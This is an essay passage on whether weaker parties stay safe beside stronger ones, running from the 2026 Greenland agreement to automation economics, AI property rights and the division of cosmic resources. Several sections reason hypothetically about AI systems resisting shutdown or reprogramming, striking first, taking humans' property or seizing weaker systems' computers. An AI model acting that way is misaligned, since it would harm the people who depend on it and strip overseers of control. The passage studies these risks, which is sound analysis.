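Russia was always Ukraine's most likely attacker, but Denmark came under pressure from its own protector, the United States. Greenland is a self-governing island of about 57,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark, and the United States has defended it since the Second World War. According to NDTV's *A Timeline Of Trump's Interest In Greenland Since 2019*, President Donald Trump first spoke of buying the island in 2019. In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, he refused to rule out taking it by force. A year later he announced a 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight European countries that opposed him. Danish media reported that Danish soldiers went to Greenland with explosives and supplies of blood.

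Four days after the tariff announcement, Trump dropped it. He also said in a speech at Davos that he would not use force, as Semafor's *Trump announces ‘framework’ on Greenland deal, drops tariff threats* (2026) reports. Several things could have changed his mind, if he ever meant to attack:

- Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had warned that an American takeover would end NATO.
- The French president raised the possibility of tariffs on American goods, according to Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish* (2026).
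- Wikipedia's *Greenland crisis* cites a poll in which 8 per cent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 per cent opposed one.
- Members of Congress from both parties flew to Copenhagen to show their support for Denmark.

The three governments signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. In the official text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the United States reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. In return, it may expand its existing base at Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may also propose other areas, but the parties must agree on the details, and disputes go to ministers if officials can't settle them within 90 days. The United States also promised to give contracts to Greenlandic firms as far as possible.

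The United States already had wide rights to build bases under a 1951 treaty, so parts of the new agreement changed little. The restrictions on Greenland's future may matter more. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) reports that the agreement has no end date and bars countries outside NATO from stationing forces on the island. If Greenland becomes independent, it will have to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations. Greenlanders kept their government and their land but lost some of their freedom to choose a different protector later.

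The European Union also supports Greenland. Its chief executive, Ursula von der Leyen, visited that month to promise a "substantial" investment. Jyllands-Posten's *EU lover milliardbeløb til Grønland* (2026) relays a report that it would total €200 million, or about €3,500 for each Greenlander. But the EU can't yet replace the American army in the Arctic.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions (Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov, 2026, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and U.S.*). Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none (Hindustan Times, *Marco Rubio hails US-Greenland deal as Denmark’s parliament approves it*). Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, had said after the signing that his government's red lines had held but that rebuilding trust would take time (Xinhua, 2026, *Danish,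 Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger*).

The argument over what Denmark had conceded resumed within days. When reporters asked Trump on 26 November whether he might withdraw troops from Europe, he complained that NATO had not helped him over Iran, then said that "we got Greenland" and that this had made him feel differently. A Danish official replied that "Trump hasn't got Greenland" (Percival, 2026, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*).

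So far, Greenland supports the view that weak countries can be safe. Nobody fired a shot, and the island remains part of Denmark. But Denmark made concessions to an ally it needed, and Trump now links those concessions to whether American soldiers stay in Europe. When he signed the agreement, he didn't answer questions about whether he still wanted to own the island. Greenland also has few people and a small garrison, and Altman found that governments still try to seize such places.

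In an essay excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal had already warned that if Russia kept Ukrainian land, other powers might be tempted to seize territory too. She argues in her book that the norm against conquest depends on American support. If so, threats from the United States weaken it more than threats from any other country.

### People beside advanced AI

Small states are an encouraging comparison for people who expect to become weak beside advanced AI systems or their owners. They show that a very large gap in power can last for decades without the stronger side taking everything. But the comparison depends on conditions among states that might not hold for people.

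The world has several great powers, and none can defeat all the others. Kuwait, Ukraine and Denmark could each ask for help from countries that had their own reasons to oppose the stronger side. If one company or government gained a decisive lead through AI, its victims would have nobody strong enough to ask for help. Several companies and at least two governments are now competing in AI, and that competition may continue. Continued competition would improve people's chances, although Fazal's buffer states also lay between competing powers. Two AI powers might both rush to seize a region's land or energy supplies, each fearing that the other would take them first.

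Snidal's argument against worrying about relative gains has the same weakness. It depends on having many players of similar strength, so it loses its force if there are only two sides, a single AI power and everyone else.

Larger states also respect small states' borders partly because they want their own borders respected. Property might play the same role for AI systems, and Guive Assadi expects AI systems that own property to have an interest in protecting everyone's property. But the owners of data centres could uphold a rule that protects data centres but not pensions or farmland, much as white Americans' land titles stayed secure while the Cherokee lost theirs.

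A small state can sometimes change protectors. Luxembourg did so in 1949, and in January 2026 Greenland's prime minister, Nielsen, could tell Trump that if Greenland had to choose, it would choose Denmark. A person whose income, news and police all come from one government's AI systems may have no such choice unless another country will let her in. The Greenland agreement also shows that a weaker party can give up future choices while keeping everything it has now.

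Public opinion and soldiers' consent may protect small states as much as foreign allies do. An American president who wanted to invade Greenland would have needed officers to plan the attack and troops to carry it out, when 73 per cent of Americans opposed it. A government with automated forces could attack without soldiers' consent or public support.

People might create some of these protections on purpose, for example by keeping several AI powers in existence and binding them to defend one another's citizens. They would probably have to do it early. Luxembourg joined NATO when the United States was looking for allies in Europe, and Ukraine had the most bargaining power while the warheads were still on its soil.

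## Living on capital in an automated economy

Singapore is safer because its people do work that larger countries pay for. Full automation, in which machines can do all the work people now do for pay, would take this protection away from almost everyone. People would live on property, such as shares, land and savings, or on payments from the state or property owners. Most would then depend on arrangements they had little power to defend.

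People could come to live mainly on capital while still earning wages, if wages became small beside the income from property. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what a person needs to stay alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. People might still find jobs. An AI system that earns $1,000 an hour designing medicines might pay someone to sweep the floor, even if it could sweep faster itself, but the sweeper's pay might not buy enough food. Barnett adds that he is forecasting wages and not welfare, because people could also live on dividends, state benefits and charity.

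### Why owners have needed workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel worked out who would receive the income in an automated economy. They started from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more than other people and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when owners needed workers to operate what they owned.

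Suppose the owners of 100 hammers rent them out for $10 a year each and earn $1,000. If they triple the number of hammers but the town has no more workers, the extra hammers add little, and the rent might fall to $2. The owners then earn $600 in total, while the workers earn more because they are better equipped. Robots that need no workers stay useful as their number grows. If 100 robots rent for $10 each and 300 still rent for $9 each, tripling the number of robots raises their owners' income from $1,000 to $2,700.

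Economists call capital and labour complements when capital does not easily replace labour, and substitutes when it does. Most evidence suggests that they have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that they are complements in the United States. This would explain why owners of capital in rich countries have long received only 20 to 40 per cent of national income. Once machines can do everything, Trammell and Patel expect the owners' share to approach 100 per cent.

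### Who would own the machines

The Gini index, here on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an idea of how unequal incomes might then become.

| | Gini index |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US share ownership | Probably well over 0.9 |
| Income under full automation, as Trammell and Patel imagine it | 0.95 |

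If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, income would be as unequal as wealth, and the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The mix also varies with wealth. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots or energy. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the shares that American households hold, while the poorest half own 1 per cent.

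Trammell and Patel chose 0.95 as an illustration. They also assume that everyone pays tax at the same rate, avoids financial disasters, saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return, though they expect the last two assumptions to fail. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

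Differences in saving would lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each own $100,000 of capital that earns 20 per cent a year. One spends half of its return and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first family has about $12 million and the second has about $910 million. The first family is much richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to just over 1 per cent.

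Until now, large fortunes have often shrunk because heirs spent them or new entrepreneurs overtook them. Under full automation, the best entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody already owned, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect most of the world to end up belonging to people who start rich, save nearly everything, take well-judged risks and bind their heirs to do the same. Poor countries would also have trouble catching up, because they have usually grown by giving underemployed workers better equipment.

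In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson responded to the fear that AI systems would take all the income. He argued that humans would own the machines by default, so they would receive the income from capital even if nobody earned a wage. If AI systems did earn wages, their owners could make so many copies that competition would drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings at more than 50 per cent.

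But Davidson says that only "a small fraction" of people would own this capital. He thinks that if AI systems do what people want, an extreme concentration of power among a few people is about ten times more likely than every human losing power. For someone who owns nothing, it would make little difference whether the income went to AI systems or to a few thousand billionaires.

### Having a say without being needed

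A democracy could tax the owners and share out the money. Trammell and Patel think this should become easier under full automation, because governments would no longer need to keep taxes on earnings low to encourage hard work. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Their main practical worry is that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, he puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, it takes him nearly a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100 per cent, it takes him less than a year.

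Such taxes also require a government that still answers to voters. Some writers expect people to lose their political power once the economy no longer needs them. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things. New technology may let more people do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, and Trammell and Patel think that with some imagination a society could give everyone enough of this kind of power to demand a say. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now get by going to the gym.

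A co-author of the gradual-disempowerment paper objected in a comment below the essay that an engineered virus kills people, so it is a weak threat against a state whose soldiers, officials and police are mostly machines. If the threat did work, the state would see a large free population as a danger and have a reason to control it. The comment adds that people's other ways of influencing the state, such as elections and the possibility of revolt, could weaken at about the same time.

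This objection seems right about viruses. In the example of the prince and the merchant family, damage protects the family only if it falls on whoever decides to seize the fortune, and a virus would mostly hurt the family's neighbours. The objection is weaker against the general idea, because people could have some power over the machines themselves. Trammell and Patel do not expect democracy to survive full automation by default.

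### Whether the law would protect people who produce nothing

Matthew Barnett defends relative decline because he thinks laws could protect people from much stronger AI systems, as they already protect people today. He points out that retired people live comfortably without working because the law protects their savings and pensions. Every individual is also far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet few people fear that everyone else will kill them and take their belongings.

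Retired people have advantages that idle owners might lack, though. They can vote, their children have influence, and most workers expect to retire one day and want the same protection. Barnett's lone individual is safe largely because the laws that protect her also protect everyone else. People living beside AI systems would be safe for the same reason only if those systems also wanted the law's protection.

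Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes that advanced AI systems should be able to earn wages and own property. This would give them a reason to want people's property protected. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that other Americans would wonder whether they might be next, and would work and invest less. An AI system with savings would have the same worry if other AI systems robbed people.

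Assadi's evidence that insecure property ruins economies comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921.

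Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't explain the whole collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property, whereas AI systems might take only humans' property, as the United States took Cherokee land but left white Americans' titles alone. Uganda's expulsion of its Asian population supports Assadi's argument better, though the prospect of economic damage didn't stop Amin from ordering it.

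### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan doubted that the Alaskan example fits, because Alaskans resemble other Americans and do useful work. People who produced nothing would be easy to tell apart from productive AI systems, so those systems need not fear being robbed themselves if people were robbed. Assadi replied by imagining three generations of AI systems, each more capable than the last. The weakest generation knows that it will one day become obsolete and have only its savings to live on, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the useful rob the useless. The most capable generation might be safe from robbery, but it would still need the weaker ones to work for it, and they might demand more pay or stop working.

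Filan noticed that AI systems could gain something from robbery that people never have. If Americans conquered Alaska, they couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, but a powerful AI system could run copies of itself on the computers of weaker ones. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy their own computers before the stronger one could take them. That threat protects them only as long as computers are easy to break.

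Animals are a harder case for Assadi. People kill pigs and take their land, although pigs plainly don't want to die. Assadi thinks this happens because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, he says, someone would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan suggests that people might be in the ants' position if AI systems developed forms of cooperation as far beyond us as language is beyond ants. He also points out that humans could already set AI systems a good example by sparing animals, yet few do, even among those who worry about AI.

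Assadi compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand most of Amazon's contracts and software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both developed under the same law and he understands enough of it to trade. The comparison works well for differences in skill. But a court would make Amazon return the cart, and both the judge and Amazon's managers are human. The dispute is over whether AI systems would maintain such courts for people.

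### Assadi's conditions

Property, for Assadi, is a focal point, meaning an arrangement that people keep to because they expect everyone else to keep to it. His argument fails if AI systems would do better by switching to a different arrangement, such as one that protects only AI systems. He therefore says that AI property rights would work best under certain conditions:

- AI improves slowly enough for people and AI systems to work together for years under the same law.
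- There are many AI systems with different abilities, and none can seize everything alone.
- AI systems have legal rights, so they have something to lose and no shared grievance against people.

A single system that didn't need anyone else would have no reason to respect property. Around the turn of 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosion in which software rapidly improves itself at 5 to 10 per cent. He told Filan he put the risk of extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 per cent even if governments followed his advice, and perhaps at twice that if they didn't.

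Having more AIs also makes the first seizure that Filan worried about more likely. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property, as he imagined, and 200 of them act independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do it. Assadi hopes that the others would punish the first thief to protect the system.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies do. Their reasoning depends on trade. Under current law, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to strike first.

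Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, fighting each other is worth 1, and suffering a surprise attack is worth 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. If peace also allows trade worth 4 to each side, peace is worth 7, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. (A side that expects an attack would still do better to attack, so trade makes peace possible but not certain.)

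Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch AI systems off would achieve less than many small contracts that a court can enforce, because people couldn't credibly commit to it as the systems grew more capable. The contracts help to solve this commitment problem.

But if people have nothing to sell, the 4 becomes 0 and both sides again have a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because AI systems could be so productive elsewhere that they would pay people to do simpler work. Assadi's argument concerns a later stage, when people live entirely on what they own. He also expects property rights to make AI safer to build, because a company that couldn't take an AI system's wages would have to create one that wanted to repay the cost of its training. Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably make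 the system safe anyway. Assadi thinks the first systems will be easy to control but the values of later ones may drift, and he wants the law to protect people by then.

### Losing ownership without theft

AI systems could end up owning nearly everything without violating anyone's property rights. Assadi expects this to happen because they would earn more than people and invest what they earned. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that people's share of capital would fall to roughly zero. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, as when factories replaced land as the best investment in Britain. People who own a little of every existing company still own no part of companies that don't exist yet, and the AI systems running those new companies would know far more about the companies' prospects than human shareholders.

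People can lose most of their share of the economy through small, repeated losses while still growing richer. Suppose the economy doubles in size repeatedly, and with each doubling a tenth of people's remaining share passes to AI systems. After ten doublings, people own 35 per cent of an economy about 1,000 times larger, so they are about 357 times richer than at the start. After 50 doublings, they are vastly richer still but own only about half of one per cent. This assumes that none of the lost share returns to people, though a tax on AI systems could return some of it.

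In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. One of his main objections is that they assume, without saying so, that people will survive, remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions alongside far cleverer machines and be able to rely on property law indefinitely. He argues that AI systems will struggle to do business if they can't own property, but will get the best returns and end up with the capital if they can. He also thinks AI systems might eventually agree to take people's property while respecting one another's, which would put people in the position of the rich but powerless minorities in Germany and Uganda.

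Mowshowitz isn't troubled by inequality in itself. He would be delighted to have 1,000 times as much as he has now, with nobody he loved aging or dying, even if other people owned galaxies. But he says this holds only if the political system is stable, and he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power.

### When others bid up land and energy

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether owning robots matters if everyone's material desires are already met. He also expects people to keep paying for art, podcasts and other work by humans because they value the human connection. He is probably right that machines could make most goods extremely cheap, but they can't make more land, and the energy available at any one time is limited.

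Barnett uses a standard economic model to show how a fixed supply of land affects wages. Output is *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (including AI workers), *K* is capital and *W* is land, and the exponents add to 1. If labour and capital both grow *s*-fold while land stays the same, wages change by a factor of *s*^(−c). If *c* is 0.05, a 100-fold expansion cuts wages by about a fifth, and it takes a million-fold expansion to halve them.

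Better technology can easily outweigh this, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years. But he thinks invention must eventually slow down. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, a growing population of AI workers could make land so expensive that a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

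The same thing can happen to someone living on property. Suppose an island has 1,000 hectares of land and 200 households that each earn $50,000 a year. A tenth of all income goes on land rent, so a hectare rents for $1,000 a year, and each household rents two hectares to grow its food. After automation, each household's income comes from dividends and is 20 times higher, at $1 million a year. The rest of the new income goes to the owners of data centres, who also want land.

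| | Income of the whole island | Rent per hectare | Household income | Cost of two hectares | Share of household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10 million | $1,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | 4% |
| Island income grows 100-fold | $1 billion | $100,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | 20% |
| Island income grows 1,000-fold | $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | 200% |

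In the second row the household is clearly better off, because it has $800,000 left after paying for its land. In the third row it can buy 20 times as many manufactured goods as before but can't afford enough land to feed itself. It reaches that point when the island's income has grown 500-fold. Its own income is the same in the last two rows, so the difference comes entirely from how much richer the others have become. Nobody has stolen anything, and every lease is legal. Because land is a positional good here, the household's relative decline has caused an absolute loss.

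The result depends on the assumptions. If only 5 per cent of the island's income were spent on land, two hectares would still take the household's entire income in the last row. But if better farming instead let the household feed itself from a hundredth of the land, its food would cost $20,000, or 2 per cent of its income. Trammell and Patel report that natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, with few signs of a rise. They presume, though, that this share would eventually reach 100 per cent in a world full of solar panels and robot factories. The danger seems distant, and better technology could delay it further.

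A household that owned its two hectares would be safe from rising rents and could become very rich. Few people own that much land, though. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what a homeowner pays for is the building and the neighbourhood. A land value tax could also force out a family that wanted to keep farming. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, land that rents for $1 million a hectare would sell for about $20 million a hectare, so a 1 per cent tax on two hectares would cost $400,000 a year.

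Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. In the last row, renting two hectares for each of the 200 households would cost $400 million, only 4 per cent of the island's income. But it would take 40 per cent of the island's land from people or AI systems that wanted it for something else. They might well resist the tax for that reason, even though they could easily afford it.

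### Proposals for sharing capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, June 2026) compares proposals for sharing the income from automation by how much control each gives people over the capital itself. It sets aside how a government would raise the money. The table lists the proposals from least control to most, with what people could do under each if the payments stopped.

| Proposal | What people receive | What they could do if it stopped |
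|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Vote for a different government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from companies that the state partly owns | Vote for a government that would use its shares differently |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Use their votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can stop some of the machines | Switch the machines off |

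Another proposal, universal basic services, would give people free food, housing and other necessities instead of cash. Some of these schemes already exist in part. Alaska's state fund pays dividends to residents, and Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services.

Trammell and Ho say it may be "too fatalistic" to fear that governments will abandon people who are no longer needed. Developed countries already make large payments to disabled, destitute and elderly people. Rich taxpayers keep paying partly because each knows that the others support a legal system that punishes cheats. But the people who receive these payments now mostly have votes and relatives whose work the country needs. After closing the assembly that might have objected, Kuwait's emir took away the citizenship of thousands of people, who then lost their state benefits.

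People given cash could buy shares or land themselves, so Trammell and Ho consider why a state might hand out capital instead. People who are used to earning a living might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very powerful owners. And a state fund could invest in companies that small savers can't. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might have to limit people's right to sell their shares or borrow against future payments, because someone who sold everything in a bad year could no longer earn the money back by working.

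Kill switches would let people shut down machines, giving them back something like the power to strike. They would threaten the owners' property, which makes them more useful as a threat than a virus that would kill the neighbours. They would also be dangerous, because hackers might gain control of them, someone might shut down a hospital's electricity in a quarrel, and a government might seize them from people it disliked. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would carry immense risks. They include it partly to show how much control a government could give people if it wanted to, and they warn that the politically possible options may start to shrink.

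## Having a smaller share of the long-run future

Suppose one of these schemes for sharing capital works, and everyone has a home, good medicine and a secure income for life. Some people could still object to losing influence, because they care about things beyond their own lives. A Welsh speaker may want children to speak Welsh in a thousand years. A conservationist may want other planets to stay wild, while a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, may want people to fill them. A secure income doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes, which depend on who controls resources and makes decisions long after these people have died.

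### A comfortable world that stops changing

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, made a related objection in an earlier essay. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes Laine's best case, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway." Everyone there lives well, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Those who do matter are important because of something they or a relative did before machines took over the work. Laine thinks readers should feel some horror at this. He mainly objects that ambition and social change would end, and he could object to that even if the people in charge had excellent values.

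Alexander describes the worry that a few immortal trillionaires will control most of the resources in space forever, but gives eight reasons to doubt it. He thinks it quite likely that governments will tax large fortunes until they even out. He also notes that the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars, so the rich would need other people to settle it. In one of his scenarios, the rich send their descendants or people they have designed, and everyone else stays on Earth. Alexander expects wealth in those colonies to be fairly equal, though he grants that we might regret losing control of the future this way. Equality among the colonists wouldn't help the Welsh speaker if none of them came from Wales.

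Even equal incomes wouldn't keep a group's influence constant. Trammell and Patel suggest that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to the people with the highest birthrates, and they leave open whether that would be good. If two groups start with a million members each, and one doubles every generation while the other stays the same size, the second group will make up less than 0.1 per cent of the population after ten generations, even though its members are as rich as everyone else.

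### Wants that run out and aims that don't

A want saturates if, beyond some amount, having more adds almost nothing. Most wants for comfort saturate, since a person can eat only so many meals and sleep in one bed. Other aims do not saturate, because someone who wants to create flourishing lives, works of art or knowledge could always create more with another planet's resources.

Unselfish aims can also be fully met with limited resources. Keeping Welsh alive, for example, might take only a few thousand families who speak it at home. Selfish aims can be unlimited. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the examples of a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and one who wants ever more shrines to himself.

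As people become extremely rich, they can fully satisfy some of their wants, so more of their money goes to aims that have no such limit. Forethought accepts that this should make people more generous, but doubts that they will spend most of their wealth on others. It estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. In a very rich world, then, people might no longer compete for food and houses but still compete over how to use the remaining resources.

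### What a fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent costs

The resources people could ever use are enormous but limited. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that space is expanding so fast that a ship or signal leaving now could never reach most of the galaxies we can see. Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies are within reach, all currently less than 16.5 billion light years away, and rounds the count to 20 billion because it is uncertain. This assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

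Suppose a group of 80 million people, 1 per cent of humanity, would control 1 per cent of these galaxies under equal shares but ends up with 0.01 per cent. The table shows what the group loses if the value of *G* galaxies grows in proportion to *G*, grows with the natural logarithm of *G*, or levels off as *G* increases.

| Value of *G* galaxies | With 1% (200 million galaxies) | With 0.01% (2 million galaxies) | Loss |
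|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *G* | 200 million | 2 million | 99% |
| Logarithmic: ln *G* | 19.1 | 14.5 | 24% |
| Saturating: *G*/(*G* + 1) | 0.999999995 | 0.9999995 | 0.00005% |

Under the linear function, every galaxy adds the same value. Under the logarithm, every tenfold increase adds the same value, so falling from 200 million galaxies to 2 million removes as much value as falling from 100 to one. The 24 per cent loss depends on the unit, and would be about 10 per cent if the group counted stars, at 100 billion to a galaxy. Under the saturating function, the first galaxy provides half of all possible value, and each further galaxy adds less than the one before.

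One way to compare these losses is to find a risk that would be equally bad for each group. For a group with linear aims, a certain fall to 0.01 per cent is as bad as a 99 per cent risk of losing every galaxy. For a group with logarithmic aims, it is as bad as a 24 per cent risk of being left with one galaxy. For a group whose aims saturate, it is as bad as a one-in-two-million risk of losing every galaxy.

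The fall in the group's share makes no difference to anyone's comfort. With 2 million galaxies, every 40 members would share one. If each galaxy had as many stars as Alexander gives for ours, that would be 10 billion stars per member.

Linear aims have implications that many people find absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, imagine a future in which 100 billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and nature has recovered. If value is linear in resources, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible. A person with linear aims would therefore give up the future of 100 billion happy people for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of human extinction. Few people would take that gamble, which is some evidence that few have linear aims.

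But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit on value alone does not easily avoid linear aims. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and there are vast numbers of civilisations elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. The same is true of a logarithm. If a million billion galaxies elsewhere are already flourishing, and the group adds its own to that total, its contribution again falls by 99 per cent. To avoid this result, a person has to care specifically about what humanity achieves, not about how good the universe is.

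### If the new owners want good things too

The 99 per cent loss also depends on the assumption that galaxies controlled by others are worth nothing to the group. Matthew Barnett would reject that assumption. He thinks it is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view to favour human values over those of AI systems, which he expects to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He notes that he also strongly disagrees with many living people but doesn't want to take away their rights.

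How much the group loses depends on how good the other owners' galaxies are by the group's standards. If its share drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the value of the whole future falls by about 1 per cent when the others' galaxies are half as good as its own, and by 90 per cent when they are a thousandth as good. If Barnett is wrong and AI systems have no experiences or preferences that count, a galaxy full of them could be worth no more than a lifeless one.

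Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, which would make the loss large for anyone with linear aims. Their evidence is thin. It includes a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, but a twofold difference is much smaller than a thousandfold one. They argue, though, that future minds might be capable of much better experiences than ours.

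### Nobody controls their descendants

Even if humans kept every galaxy, they could still lose their current values. A Norse farmer from the year 900 would probably be appalled by modern Norway, where hardly anyone worships Odin. Few Norwegians wish he had been able to prevent this. Forethought compares moral change to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People who could redesign their own minds might diverge much further than people have so far.

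Many people might not want the values they would reach after long reflection. Forethought suspects that some would see their wiser selves as alien and ignore their advice. It says the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea at greater length.

This is a good reason to doubt that human control guarantees a future we would like, but it doesn't make influence worthless. Parents can't decide what their great-grandchildren will believe, but they can teach their children a language, found schools and pass laws, and the great-grandchildren will start from there. A group with a hundredth of its former influence has much less say in that starting point. The Norse farmer's descendants could also consider his beliefs and reject them for themselves, which is different from having a stronger group choose their beliefs.

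### Wanting a share and being owed one

A man who wants a shrine to himself on every planet is not wronged if he doesn't get them. The same seems true of a utilitarian who wants 200 million galaxies full of happy people, since nobody made the galaxies or promised her any. If she ends up with 2 million, a defender of the rising-tide argument can say that she has gained, because she controls none today.

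But whoever gets the other galaxies wasn't owed them either, even a company whose ships arrive first. The company's claim may also fail Robert Nozick's test of leaving others no worse off, because someone else could have settled those galaxies.

If neither side has a prior claim to the resources in space, people would have to agree on a rule for dividing them. An equal division would give each living person about two and a half galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this might leave many galaxies with people who have no use for them or would use them for harm. They also consider giving resources to whoever arrives first, which could leave most of space to the few people most willing and able to grab it. Some people would regard either rule as a catastrophe, so a living person has a stronger claim to help choose the rule than to receive any particular share.

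### Trading with people who want something else

Groups that want different things may be able to make deals that satisfy each of them. Toby Ord called such deals "moral trade" in his 2015 *Ethics* article *Moral Trade*. Forethought gives the example of a large group that would be satisfied with a good society in the Milky Way and a small group that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, each gets almost everything it wants.

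Having a smaller share matters much less to people whose aims can be fully met with limited resources, because they can trade. A group that owns 2 million galaxies but cares only about the Milky Way could offer all of them in exchange for it. But the group needs something to offer, so a fall in its share from 0.01 per cent to nothing would be much worse for it than a fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

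Two groups with linear aims gain less from trade because both want the same galaxies. They might create something that satisfies both, such as a very happy and very wise society if one group values happiness and the other values wisdom. But Forethought doubts this will be possible when each group's ideal is very specific. It compares such groups to worshippers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship.

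Bargaining can also make the future worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few such threats could cause enough suffering to outweigh much of the good in the future. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who do.

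Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from fighting until one wins everything. As in James Fearon's account of war, both sides can gain by settling because fighting wastes resources. But a group with only a 0.01 per cent chance of winning can expect almost nothing from fighting, so its rival has little reason to offer it much. Trade can make up for a small share of resources, but a group usually gets good terms only while it still has some power.

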